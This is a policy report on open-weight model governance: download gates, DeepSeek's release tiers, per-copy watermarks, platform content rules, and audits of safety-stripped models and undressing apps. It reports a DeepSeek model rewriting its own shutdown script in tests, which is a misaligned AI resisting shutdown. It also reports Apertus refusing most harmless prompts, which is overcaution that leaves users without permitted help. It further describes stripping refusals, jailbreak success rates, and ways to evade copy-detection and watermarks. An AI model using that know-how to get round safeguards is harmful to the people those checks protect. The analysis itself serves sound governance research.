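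Longpre and colleagues say gating is rising, and their ratios imply that gated models' share of downloads did go up in 2025, from an average of about 2.7% in earlier years. But much of the growth seems to have come before 2025. Models with a simple click-through rose from 1.0% of downloads in 2023 to 3.3% in 2024, then fell to 2.4% in 2025.

These figures measure downloads, so they don't show what share of models have gates. Annotators recorded whether each model had a gate when they checked it, so if an owner had added one a year after release, the earlier downloads would presumably count as gated too.

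The study doesn't test whether gates reduce downloads. Someone could use its weekly counts to compare a model's downloads before and after its owner added a gate. They would need to find out when the gate was added and also count downloads of repackaged copies, because a fall in downloads from Meta's own page could be offset by an equal rise in downloads of lmstudio-community's copies of the same model.

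### The gate on Apertus 1.5

Apertus 1.5, a pair of models from the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, is an example of modest gating. According to *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), the gate on Hugging Face records each user's agreement to the acceptable-use policy and lets the developers tell people who deploy the models about updates. The weights have an Apache-2.0 licence.

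The gate offers little protection against deliberate misuse, and the developers don't rely on it for that. They assume that anyone who has the weights can remove the models' training to refuse harmful requests. Before release, they therefore made versions of every candidate model with this training removed and gave outside evaluators access to them. They tested by hand whether the models would help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and child sexual abuse. A single risk that was both severe and likely could have stopped the release.

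The safeguards were fairly weak even before anyone removed them. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the smaller model complied with 1.3% of direct requests but 31.5% of those that used human-written tricks to get round its refusals. Xu and colleagues conclude that the main defence against malicious use is the models' limited ability. That is less reassuring as more capable models are released.

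The developers also publish models from earlier stages of training behind the same gate. After its first round of fine-tuning, the smaller model refused 3.6% of a set of mostly harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and by the end of training it refused 81.5%. Someone who wants a more compliant Apertus can download the earlier version and may not need to remove the refusals from the finished model. Honest users also have a reason to download the earlier version, because the finished model refuses so many harmless requests.

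### Conditions for releasing the weights

A developer may decide that a model is too dangerous to release even behind a gate. On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of how it makes this decision. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the company approves its online service and its downloadable weights separately, so it may offer a model on its website without releasing the weights.

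Every model that DeepSeek plans to release openly has to be tested without the filters that protect the online service, because those filters don't come with the weights. The tests cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, large-scale manipulation and loss of human control. In a November evaluation by Concordia AI, a Chinese AI-safety organisation, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the filters and 12% of the time with them.

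DeepSeek then compares the model with its rivals in each area of risk. 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, describes three levels:

| Level | The model's result in an area of risk | Condition for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Routine evaluation |
| L2 | At least equal to that model, but below the leading models of any kind | Analysis against fixed "red lines", strict safeguards, committee approval and possibly a staged release |
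| L3 | At least equal to the leading models | No release unless the analysis shows a documented margin of safety |

Comparing a model with existing open models makes some sense, because withholding it achieves little if a more dangerous one is already available. But each new release can raise the level of danger that the comparison permits. A DeepSeek model that counted as L2 in January could drop to L1 in June because a rival had released something stronger, although the model itself was no safer. If several companies used the same rule, each could cite the others' releases to justify its own. Only the red lines would stop this, and L1 models don't have to be analysed against them.

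Outsiders would also find it hard to check the decisions. DeepSeek records the safety margin internally, and the ethics committee that approves releases at L2 and above consists of at least seven people from the company's teams. It can invite outside experts when necessary, according to *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026).

The policy refers to licences and acceptable-use terms that cover all four kinds of harm, but DeepSeek releases most of its weights under the MIT licence, which contains no such restrictions. The policy's status is also uncertain. 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) reports that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website by 4 December, and relies on copies that users had saved.

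观察者网 reports that Alibaba and Tencent plan to make their advanced models less capable of cyberattacks because of the risks of releasing weights. Unlike a download gate, this limit would carry over to every copy of the model, though someone with suitable data could try to train the ability back in.

### Copies without the gate

A gate covers only the repository it is set on. Anyone who gets through Meta's gate can upload the weights, or a derivative, to a new repository that is open by default. A compressed copy of Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, one of the most-downloaded models of its year, is on its own page outside Meta's gate. The gate on Apertus is just as easy to avoid, because Apache-2.0 lets people redistribute the weights without adding a gate.

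Users know about this workaround. In *Unable to access Llama 3.3 despite attaining it through Llama.com*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, someone explained that Meta's staff decide who gets access and that the platform doesn't normally intervene. They added that other models were available "if you look for them".

Hugging Face could compare each upload with the gated models on its platform and add the same gate to anything similar enough. An unchanged copy of Llama would be easy to catch because its hash would match. A four-bit copy has a different hash, but its rounded weights stay close to the originals, so a program could convert them back to the original format and compare. Ordinary fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so the comparison should often work for fine-tuned copies too.

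Someone hiding a copy could defeat the check by reordering the units within a layer of the neural network. If the units' connections move with them, the model's answers stay the same, but a number-by-number comparison of the weights would miss the copy unless the checker first worked out the new order. The uploader could also use Llama's answers to train a different model, which would have no weights in common with Llama.

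Many hobbyists publish only an adapter, a small file of adjustments that users add to the original model. An adapter contains none of Meta's weights, so the check would find nothing to match. Users would still need the original model, but they could download an ungated copy.

If the check also wrongly matched 1% of about 3,000 daily uploads, it would put somebody else's gate on 30 models a day, or about 11,000 a year. This would be a nuisance with automatic approval, but a gate that required manual approval could cut a developer's users off from a model the gate's owner had nothing to do with.

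Even when a platform correctly matches a derivative to a gated model, someone has to approve the derivative's users. If Meta did this for every Llama derivative, it would control access to other people's work and collect their users' email addresses. If the hobbyist who made the derivative did it, they could approve everyone automatically. The best compromise is to copy the terms and the click-through but leave approval to the uploader. This would show honest users Meta's rules, though it wouldn't keep anyone out. The platform should carry over manual approval only for near-identical copies of models whose owners gated them because of a specific danger.

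### A different watermark in each copy

A watermark could help an owner find out who leaked a gated model. The platform would change the weights slightly for each downloader, so every copy contained a different hidden number. If the weights appeared on a public page, the owner could subtract the original weights, read the number and look up the account that downloaded that copy.

A watermark needs at least 25 binary digits to give each of Hugging Face's 18 million users a unique number, but in practice that is too short. More than half of the 33.6 million possible numbers would belong to somebody, so a damaged watermark could easily point to an innocent user. With 64 digits, a random number would almost never match a real account.

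The watermark could survive compression if the platform spread each digit across many weights. Rounding to four bits would usually erase a digit hidden in a single weight. A model with a billion weights has about 15.6 million for each of the 64 digits. If the platform nudged all of them in a secret pattern, the rounding errors would largely cancel out when the owner added up the results. In principle, a nudge only a thousandth the size of a typical rounding error would still produce a signal about four times as large as the remaining noise.

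The watermark is much harder to protect from someone who has several copies. With two copies, they can see which weights differ and set each to the midpoint, which erases the digits on which the watermarks disagree, about half of the total. With three copies, only about 16 of the 64 digits remain, and roughly 275 of the 18 million accounts would match those by chance. A basic Hugging Face gate asks only for a username and an email address, so one person could collect three copies by opening three accounts. Longer and cleverer watermarks would still work against someone with more copies, but the platform would need to verify people's identities to limit how many each person could collect.

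Watermarks would also interfere with signing, because Meta's signature on the original would fail on every altered copy. Meta or the platform would have to sign each copy separately.

A watermark match identifies the account that downloaded the file, but the leak might have come from a colleague or a stolen laptop. The watermark is in the weights, not the model's output, so it wouldn't help identify who made a fake nude. Watermarked copies make the most sense for releases to a few dozen vetted laboratories, where the owner knows every recipient and nobody can easily get several copies.

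### What gates cost honest users

Gates often disrupt automated systems. A script can download an ungated model without anyone's help, but for a gated one somebody has to accept the terms in a browser, create a token and store it on every machine that needs it. *Deploy a Gated Model*, a guide from the cloud company Exoscale, uses Llama 3.2 1B Instruct as its example. An expired token or an unaccepted licence causes an "Access Denied" error, and the guide advises users to wait a few minutes after accepting the licence before trying again.

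Gating can cause problems long after the first installation. Dell Enterprise Hub, a catalogue of models for Dell's servers, is moving to software packages that leave out the weights and download them when the program starts. For gated models, these packages need a token. If the token has expired or the model's owner has withdrawn access, the program may fail when it restarts, unless the company using it has kept its own copy of the weights.

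Each person needs their own approval, so a team of ten engineers may need ten. Manual approval also takes time. Hugging Face's *Gated datasets*, which describes the same system for data, includes sample text telling applicants that a request "may take 2-3 days". Some people have to apply twice. Shao's *Meta LLaMA model access granted but still restricted on Hugging Face* describes an academic user who had approval from Meta's website but still couldn't open the models on Hugging Face. Another forum member replied that the two approvals were probably independent.

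Refusal is worse because there may be no appeal. According to Hugging Face, an account can't apply again once an owner rejects it, and rejection from a gated collection covers every model in it. In *Request for reconsideration of gated model access* (hallowheart), a user from the Harbin Institute of Technology in China asked Meta to reconsider its refusal of access to SAM 3, an image model, for non-commercial research on robots. The post gives no reason for the refusal, though export rules may have played a part. It is unclear how often such refusals happen, as Hugging Face doesn't appear to publish rejection rates.

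Gating also lets the owner download a list of everyone who requested access, with each person's name, username, email address and time of request. The owner may also use the form to collect their employer, country and intended use. If the model has dangerous biological or cyber abilities, the list would help a spy or criminal find people to target. Anyone with an account can set up a gate, so the person collecting these details may be anonymous.

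Hugging Face could reduce this risk by withholding users' email addresses from model owners and forwarding the owners' messages instead. The Apertus team could still tell its users about updates, and owners who approve everyone automatically would not need to see the addresses.

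## Content rules and automated checks on uploads

Platforms use content rules to decide whether to host a model at all, whatever its licence, and gates to limit who can download it. GitHub and Hugging Face both have rules against attack code and sexual deepfakes. The staff who apply these rules can't tell a model's purpose from its weights, so they rely heavily on what uploaders write about it.

### GitHub's rules

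GitHub doesn't allow people to use the platform "in direct support of unlawful attacks that cause technical harms", such as downtime or data loss. For example, a user may not store a malicious program there for victims to download, or use a repository to control infected computers.

The rule leaves a lot of room for research. Users may publish malware samples and exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to break into a system. Defenders need exploits to find out whether their machines are vulnerable, so GitHub treats this material as dual-use and assumes people who post it mean well. It recommends but doesn't require a warning and a contact address. The allowance doesn't seem to extend to npm, where people install and run code instead of studying it. A researcher could post a password-stealing program on GitHub for colleagues to analyse, but an npm package containing the same program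 might steal the passwords of anyone who installed it by mistake.

GitHub arrived at this position through a series of disputes, which Gorwa and Veale group under fair use, exploit toolkits and image-based abuse. In October 2020 the American recording industry's trade body asked GitHub to remove youtube-dl, a program that downloads online videos, pointing out that the program's automated tests used songs by major artists. GitHub took the project down but restored it in November, after someone removed those tests. Journalists and archivists also use the program, and without the songs there was much less to suggest that it was meant for piracy.

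In March 2021, GitHub removed a researcher's exploit for Microsoft Exchange, email server software, while criminals were using the same flaws to break into thousands of organisations. Microsoft had released a fix, but many servers didn't have it yet. Researchers objected, partly because Microsoft owns GitHub and the exploit targeted a Microsoft product. GitHub then asked for comments on new rules, and its *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021) announced that GitHub would explicitly permit dual-use security research.

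GitHub can restrict an exploit if attackers are distributing it through the platform on a very large scale. It usually puts the exploit behind a login and lifts the restriction later where it can. Removal is a last resort, and the owner can appeal. Requiring a login stops malware from fetching the file automatically but lets researchers with accounts keep working on it.

GitHub's rule on sexual deepfakes is stricter. It bans any project that is designed for, encourages or even suggests making nonconsensual intimate imagery with AI. Staff look at how a project is configured and marketed, its documentation, the sites it links to and the help its maintainers give. If two people publish the same face-swapping program, and one shows how to put an actor's face on a stunt double while the other links to a forum for fake celebrity pornography, GitHub could remove only the second.

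In 2019 GitHub removed copies of DeepNude, an app that turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes. The decision was easy because the app had hardly any other use. The face-swapping program is a harder case because its second publisher could delete the link and upload the program again, and the program would work just as well.

### Hugging Face's rules

Hugging Face's current content policy is dated 10 April 2025. ConductAtlas, a service that archives platform rules, lists no changes to it up to October 2026 on its page *Hugging Face Content Policy*.

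The policy's clauses on attack code cover content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices". They also cover content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code", according to the extract in ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*. Unlike GitHub's policy, they have no exception for research. Read broadly, the second clause could cover any good coding model, because someone who gets round its refusals can make it write a virus. Hugging Face obviously doesn't apply it that way, so in practice a lot depends on what the uploader designed the model to do.

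ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy* shows that the policy also restricts sexual content "used for harassment, bullying, or created without explicit consent", and any sexual content involving minors. Consent has been central to Hugging Face's approach since 2023, when its *Announcing our new Community Policy* explained that consent should cover how people's identities appear as well as what users see. GitHub's wording is clearer because it names the tools for making such images. A file of weights isn't a sexual image, so to apply the policy to a model, Hugging Face's staff have to treat the model as equivalent to the images it can make.

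Another clause in Hugging Face's policy, apparently written for users in Australia, requires uploaders to take steps beforehand to reduce the risk that people will use their content to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. Hugging Face can remove content or close accounts when users break the policy. Users who disagree can complain to the company or go to an independent dispute-settlement body.

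Hugging Face seems to rely on other people to find violations. In July 2025, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported on models that users had re-uploaded there after Civitai banned them. The models were still online more than a week later. Journalists at the news site Transformer sent Hugging Face the addresses of several sexual deepfake models, including one of an actress who looked like a teenager. According to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, the company removed some, left others up, and didn't ban the main uploaders. When asked for comment, its spokeswoman encouraged people to report such content.

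### A hacking model that Hugging Face removed

In early October 2026 Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3, a capable Chinese open-weight model. The uploader had removed the model's refusals and advertised it for offensive hacking. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported in November that similar models were still available. The same uploader had posted another version of GLM-5.3, advertised as having no safeguards, but the advertisement didn't mention hacking. Users had to accept conditions to download it.

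The difference between those two models fits the policy reasonably well. An uploader who advertises a model for attacks has more or less admitted designing it for that purpose, while a model that never refuses could have many uses. But other uploaders were still openly advertising models for offensive hacking, and one claimed to have tested a model by having it write working ransomware. Hugging Face didn't answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed only one. Perhaps somebody had reported only that model.

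If Hugging Face applied its rule consistently, it would remove all the models that uploaders advertise for attacks. This would be worth doing because it would make those models harder for inexperienced criminals to find and would show uploaders where the limit is. But uploaders would soon learn to leave the word "offensive" off the page, and equally capable models with blander descriptions would stay up.

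### Whether to host safety-stripped models

Most safety-stripped models aren't advertised for criminal use. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had more than 6,000 safety-stripped models made with one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024. By July 2026, the platform had more than 6,500 models under three common labels for such models, according to Stokel-Walker.

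The main argument for hosting models with few safeguards is that honest people need them too. Security staff often have to ask about malware or break into their own systems, and an ordinary model may refuse to help. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the safeguards on other companies' hosted models blocked its investigation of a break-in, while the attackers were bound by no usage policy. The company advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines, but says this is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

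Supporters also object to treating the removal of refusals as a sign of bad intent. The developer of one removal tool told Stokel-Walker that it simply turns a model into "an answering machine", and says most of the demand is for legitimate research. He has an interest in saying so, but ordinary users have reasons to want fewer refusals. For example, Apertus 1.5 refuses most of a set of largely harmless prompts.

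Determined criminals can also remove a model's refusals themselves, and this has become easier. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found that people published about 89 new safety-stripped models a month on Hugging Face before a free tool automated the work in late 2025, and about 338 a month afterwards. A ban on uploading such models would therefore hinder a capable criminal less than it once would have.

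Opponents reply that most people who might misuse a model aren't determined criminals. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that criminals could do the work themselves, but told Stokel-Walker that offering finished models to everyone is a different matter. *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese report on the dispute, notes that Woodward also considers unrestricted models useful for defence. It also quotes Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, who thinks the benefits don't justify the risk because nobody can control a model after its release.

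There is good evidence that criminals use these models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes cybercriminals increasingly using them to run malicious services. 10a Labs looked at 1,643 GitHub applications built on safety-stripped models and classified 411 of them, or 25%, as explicitly malicious. The other 75% could have been for good or bad purposes. The researchers could not observe who used the applications, so these figures don't show what share of use is criminal.

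In *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), 20 models modified to remove refusals complied with far more unsafe requests than unmodified models, which complied with an average of 19.2%. Removing refusals doesn't make a weak model better at hacking, but GLM-5.3 is a greater concern because it is already capable. In tests by Anthropic that Stokel-Walker cites, it wrote working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts, and a version without its safety restrictions complied with every harmful request in a separate test.

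A ban on every safety-stripped model would therefore cover thousands of small models that add little danger. A better rule would depend on what the model can do. Hugging Face could leave a small role-playing model alone but require human approval to download a safety-stripped version of a model that can write working exploits. Somebody would have to test the most capable base models, but there are only a few dozen, and the results could also be applied to their derivatives. The platform would still depend on uploaders to name the base model. Andrew Arditi, who helped discover how refusals work inside a model, says he feels "a bit torn" and also wants something between full control by developers and no safeguards at all.

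### Lower visibility, warning tags and requested gates

Hugging Face has several responses short of removal. Its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* (2023) says that when users flag a model as high-risk, staff consider showing it less in trending lists and feeds, asking the owner to gate it or make it private, or disabling access. The current policy still includes "Unranking the Content" as a penalty, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face may unrank Content* (2026).

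Lower visibility suits a model such as GPT-4chan, which a few researchers might need and many others might try out of curiosity. It doesn't affect applications that fetch a model by name. Hugging Face doesn't appear to publish figures on how often it hides models this way or how much downloads fall afterwards.

The platform also has a "Not For All Audiences" tag for violent and sexual material. Visitors to a tagged repository see a pop-up and have to click "View Content" to continue. They can turn the warning off in their settings. Anyone can propose the tag, but the owner has to accept it.

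Labelling is meant to spare people material they didn't ask for, and it does that well. It won't deter someone who wants the material, and can even help them find it. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), an audit for the European non-profit AI Forensics, found tools for digitally undressing people by searching Hugging Face for demos tagged "not safe for work".

Asking uploaders to gate their models has a similar weakness, because they can refuse, or agree and leave automatic approval switched on. GitHub's approach to exploits is firmer because GitHub imposes the login itself. Hugging Face should likewise impose the gate on models it considers high-risk and choose the approval setting.

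All these steps usually begin with a report. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, reporting a repository opens a public discussion on its page. This works for a broken file or a licensing mistake, but it is a terrible way for a woman to report a model trained on photographs of her, because it publicly links her complaint to the model. She can email the company instead, but the report button should offer a private option.

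### What upload scanners find

Hugging Face scans uploaded files, and users can see the results before they download a model, according to *Hugging Face*, a guide from eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. ClamAV, a free antivirus program, checks for known malware. Picklescan checks files in pickle, one of the older formats that can carry harmful code. Protect AI, a security company, runs further checks for malicious code in models.

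Another scanner looks for passwords and access tokens that developers have uploaded by accident, and Hugging Face emails the developer if it finds one that works. GitHub can block such an upload before it becomes public. Few people object to these checks, which protect the developers themselves.

Malware scanners miss some malicious files, particularly when attackers package them in an unusual way. heise's *Hugging Face* reports that two malicious models got through because their makers had used a different compression format from the usual one. ClamAV and Protect AI found no problem, and Picklescan apparently didn't recognise the files as pickles.

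Safer file formats help, but some models also need Python code from the repository to run. A user allows this by changing one setting, and the code can then do anything the user's other programs can. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) examined about 45,000 repositories with such code on five model platforms. It found that unsafe default settings were common, security enforcement varied between platforms, and many developers didn't understand the risk.

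In November 2026 an attacker exploited this with an AI agent. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes how the agent uploaded a fake version of Llama 3.2 1B whose code stole passwords. The agent then ran the code on its own machine and published its operator's keys. Five hours later the same account uploaded another fake model with no weights, and Hugging Face's scanners showed no warning. The platform disabled all 13 repositories that day, and the security company JFrog found no sign of real victims.

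Malicious model files appear to be rare. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a researcher checked all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five with malicious content. People had downloaded them 2,428 times. Two were supposedly "uncensored" models with a Windows program hidden after the weights, so the likely victims included people looking for a model with its safeguards removed.

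That count covers only malicious models. In December, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* on pages that steer visitors towards password-stealing malware. A scanner that checks only uploaded files could miss such a page, because the malware is on another site.

None of these scanners tests what a model can do. A model with its safeguards removed, published in the safetensors format with no scripts or leaked passwords, would get a clean result even if it wrote ransomware on request. A harmless model for sorting photographs of flowers might get a warning because its developer saved it in the pickle format. *AI Model Security*, from the software security company Sonatype, notes that training data can also be harmful, even when a model contains no malware. Users could easily mistake a clean scan for approval of the model,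 so the platform should label the result "no malware found" instead of "safe".

### The AI Forensics audit

A platform can learn much more about a model that runs on its own servers. In summer 2026, Bouchaud and Semenzin of AI Forensics studied how well Spaces, Hugging Face's browser demos, prevented nonconsensual intimate imagery. They examined the demos' code and models, and the requests people made.

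To examine the code, the researchers collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces in each of 14 categories on 25 June. They gave the source code of those that produced images or video to a language model, GLM-5.2, and asked whether the developer had added any moderation. Of these nearly 500 Spaces, only 3% (about 15) checked the output, and none checked the user's text or photographs. Most of the 15 used a free filter that comes with Stable Diffusion and blocks images that look sexually explicit.

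The code alone can't show whether a Space is dangerous, because the model inside it might refuse harmful requests or be unable to carry them out. Bouchaud and Semenzin therefore tested the models behind the nine image-editing Spaces that Hugging Face ranked as most relevant. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a woman, so no real person was involved, and asked it in plain words to undress her. Seven of the nine did. The sample is small, but these were prominent demos and the researchers didn't try to trick the models.

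They then set up their own image-editing Spaces to see what people would ask for. The Spaces didn't advertise sexual content and never produced an image. Every visitor got an error message, and the researchers recorded the request but nothing about who sent it. In a week they collected 1,081 different requests in 33 languages. They had an AI model, Gemma 4, classify the requests and checked some of its answers by hand.

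| Type of request | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 73% of all requests | 789 |
| Undressing or sexualising a person in the photograph | 83% of sexual requests | 655 |
| Targeting a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 |

Women made up 95% of the people users wanted to undress or sexualise. Only 3.6% of requests involved a recognisable person such as a celebrity, so a filter for famous faces would miss nearly all the requests.

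Bouchaud and Semenzin go too far in calling the 73% a lower bound on the grounds that demos that advertise sexual content would presumably attract more of it. A visitor who got an error message might have reworded the request and retried several times, and each version would count separately. People with ordinary photographs to edit may have given up sooner. Because the researchers didn't record who sent each request, nobody can tell how many people were involved. They also couldn't tell how many of the photographs showed real people. Even so, it is alarming that demos nobody had advertised for the purpose received dozens of requests about minors in one week.

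The audit also found posts on Hugging Face that compared undressing tools on price, anatomical accuracy and how well they preserved a person's face. These posts clearly break the company's rules, and staff could find them with an ordinary text search and remove them.

### Hugging Face's reply and Senator Hassan's letter

AI Forensics showed Hugging Face its findings before publishing them on 28 July. According to Loupia's *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (2026), France's High Commissioner for Children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the matter to the European Commission, the French media regulator and a police reporting service. An EU ban on nudification apps took effect a few months later.

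Two days after the audit, Margaret Hassan, the senior Democrat on the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee, wrote to Hugging Face's chief executive. According to her letter (Joint Economic Committee, 2026), in statements to *Wired* the company had reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in how some developers of image-editing tools used safeguards, and had said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform wasn't technically possible.

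Hassan asked whether the company had ever tried such filtering, and what had prevented it. She also asked how Hugging Face reviewed image-editing tools before they became public, how many could make nonconsensual intimate imagery, how many it had removed, and how victims could report one. She set a deadline of 20 August, but Hugging Face doesn't appear to have published an answer.

Hugging Face's technical objection is plausible, though limited. Each Space is a separate program written by its developer. One might take a photograph and a sentence, another might take a voice recording, and a third might send everything to another company's servers. No single filter would work for all of them, and Hugging Face hosts 1.5 million Spaces.

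Hugging Face already sorts Spaces into categories, so it could require deepfake filters only on Spaces that edit photographs of people. It could also add a standard image filter to the templates that developers start from, so that developers who didn't want it would have to remove it. Filters would sometimes block medical illustrations or classical nudes by mistake, so developers with a good reason could ask for an exemption.

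### Testing hosted apps automatically

On 5 August AI Forensics announced a prototype that tests whether a hosted app can make nonconsensual intimate imagery. The researchers ran it on Hugging Face's Spaces, where it automatically identified apps that could. The project's web page, *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), presents this as proof that automatic detection is technically feasible.

This avoids much of Hugging Face's objection, because the tester only has to use the app as a visitor would and look at the result, without filtering anyone's requests or understanding the app's code. Hugging Face could run this test when a developer publishes an image-editing Space and again after every update. If the Space failed, the platform could suspend it until the developer added a filter.

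Developers could cheat by making an app refuse the test picture but accept other photographs, so the platform would have to keep changing the pictures. They could also run the model on outside servers and replace it after the test without changing the Space. Random repeat tests would catch some of these changes. In many countries, testers also can't lawfully generate sexual images of children, even to find out whether an app would make them.

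The announcement gives no error rates for the prototype. They matter a great deal if a platform wants to test everything it hosts.

### False alarms when targets are rare

If Hugging Face had a detector for models with their safeguards removed, roughly one repository in 235 would be a target. This estimate compares the 12,360 repositories, including 178 datasets, that 10a Labs found to be connected with the removal of safeguards with the roughly 2.9 million models on Hugging Face in July. The repositories were published between January 2024 and early March 2026.

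Assume that the detector correctly flags 95% of the targets and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. These rates are invented for the example, but they would be good for such a difficult task. A scan of the whole catalogue would give these results:

| | Targets | Other repositories | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 11,742 | 28,876 | 40,618 |
| Not flagged | 618 | 2,858,764 | 2,859,382 |
| Total | 12,360 | 2,887,640 | 2,900,000 |

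Only 11,742 of the 40,618 flags (about 29%) would be correct. The detector is rarely wrong about any particular model, but there are so many harmless models that 1% of them outnumber all the targets. If Hugging Face automatically removed everything the detector flagged, it would take down more than two legitimate repositories for every target.

Even perfect detection would raise the share of correct flags only slightly, to 30%, if the false alarm rate stayed the same. Cutting that rate to 0.1% would raise the share to 80%. A platform that wants to use a detector should therefore worry most about how often it wrongly flags people.

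Human reviewers could check the flags, but at ten minutes each, the 40,618 flags would take one person about 6,800 hours, or around four years. Checking only new uploads would take much less work. 10a Labs counted roughly 1,000 safety-stripped uploads a month in early 2026, or about 33 a day, and Hugging Face receives about 3,000 models a day in total. At those rates, the same detector would produce about 61 flags a day, half of them correct, which two reviewers could handle.

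The platform could also run a second test on everything the first one flagged. If the second test had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's, about 97% of the remaining flags would be right. In practice the mistakes would probably overlap, because two tests that look for missing refusals would both flag the many models that were never trained to refuse requests, including the unfinished versions that researchers study.

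It takes less work to start with models whose uploaders say they have removed the safeguards. 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for telltale words and the work of known producers, then had GPT-5 sort the 17,727 candidates and kept 12,360. If GPT-5 sorted them correctly, about 70% of the candidates were targets, and nobody had to run any of them to find out. This works because uploaders want people to find their models. If Hugging Face began removing the models this search found, many uploaders would change their wording and the search would become less effective. Lin and colleagues instead traced how models derive from one another, which can identify a model without safeguards even if its page doesn't mention that they were removed.

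Hugging Face's policy doesn't ban models with their safeguards removed as such, so even a correct flag wouldn't show that an uploader had broken a rule. A reviewer would still have to decide whether someone had designed the model for attacks or had only made it answer more questions. Automated tests are better suited to hosted image apps. If an app produces a fake nude of the person in a test photograph, that alone is strong evidence that it needs a filter.

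## Copies, mirrors and moves to other platforms

After a platform removes a model, people can often get the same model from another account, another platform or a stranger's computer. A September 2026 study by 10a Labs shows how widely people copy safety-stripped language models. The 12,360 Hugging Face repositories that GPT-5 identified for the study fall into four groups:

| Type of repository | Number |
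|---|---|
| Original safety-stripped models | 3,471 |
| Repackaged copies | 8,164 |
| Merges with other models | 547 |
| Malicious datasets | 178 |

Each original model had about 2.4 copies on average, but one producer's 192 models had roughly 1,800 copies on other people's accounts, or more than nine each. Other producers' models had about two each.

These counts are rough. Nobody checked GPT-5's sorting by hand, so its error rate is unknown, and the search didn't cover other model platforms, such as ModelScope in China. The researchers also counted each repository separately, even though one person can publish the same model in several. Triangle104, a large repackager, had four repositories for one safety-stripped version of IBM's Granite, each with a slightly different compression setting. All four would disappear if the account were removed, so a model with several copies may still depend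 on one person.

### Why the copies outlast the original

If Hugging Face deletes a safety-stripped version of Llama, any repackaged copy keeps working, because it contains all the model's weights. Ollama's registry may also have a copy, which Hugging Face can't delete. Banning the stripped version's producer wouldn't remove most copies either, because they are usually on other people's accounts. Only 24% of producers also publish repackaged copies.

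When Hugging Face removes a model, it could look for copies by listing every repository that names that model as its parent. 10a Labs identified the underlying model family for about 94% of the repositories it found, so most of them contain some clue to their origin. Repackagers also have a reason to name the parent, because they want people to find their files.

### Repackagers and the Ollama registry

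At least 1,055 producers made the originals, and 61% of them published only one. Repackaging is far more concentrated. At least 1,011 repackagers made copies, but three accounts made 52% of them: mradermacher with 2,905, Triangle104 with 936 and a student's account with 364. The team behind mradermacher takes requests from the public and has automated part of the work.

10a Labs argues that changes at a few repackagers would affect supply more than similar action against producers. This is probably true at first, but nobody has tested how long the effect would last. Compressing a model takes little skill, and other groups already run automated services that do it. If Hugging Face banned mradermacher, people would presumably send their requests to one of those services.

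Hugging Face would do better to set conditions for accounts that repackage models in bulk. Their software could check each parent model, copy any access gate to the new version, and refuse models that Hugging Face has removed for breaking its rules. It could also delete existing copies when the platform removes the parent. A handful of programmers could make these changes, which would cover thousands of future copies.

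Ollama's registry is another useful place to limit misuse because many developers get their models through it. Of the 1,643 GitHub applications built on safety-stripped models, 43% mentioned Ollama in their instructions, while 14% mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face. The Dolphin model family powered 499 applications, mainly because developers can install it from Ollama with a single command.

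Ollama could therefore affect many applications by changing how it offers a few models. Removing Dolphin would break a lot of software with legitimate uses, so Ollama should require approval only for the most capable safety-stripped models. Hugging Face could do the same.

The evidence for Ollama's influence is only suggestive. Developers created about 30 of these applications a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The increase began before the free tool for removing refusals came out, so 10a Labs concludes that easy installation matters more than the number of models available. But activity across GitHub was also growing quickly, and a developer who mentions Ollama may mean the program, which can run models from other sources. Most of the applications probably had few users, since they averaged about seven stars (a star is a user's bookmark).

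### The disappearance of Triangle104

Triangle104's account and models disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs had collected the data for its study. It is unclear whether the platform or the owner removed them. The removal took down 11% of the study's repackaged copies at once, making it the closest thing to a test of acting against a large repackager.

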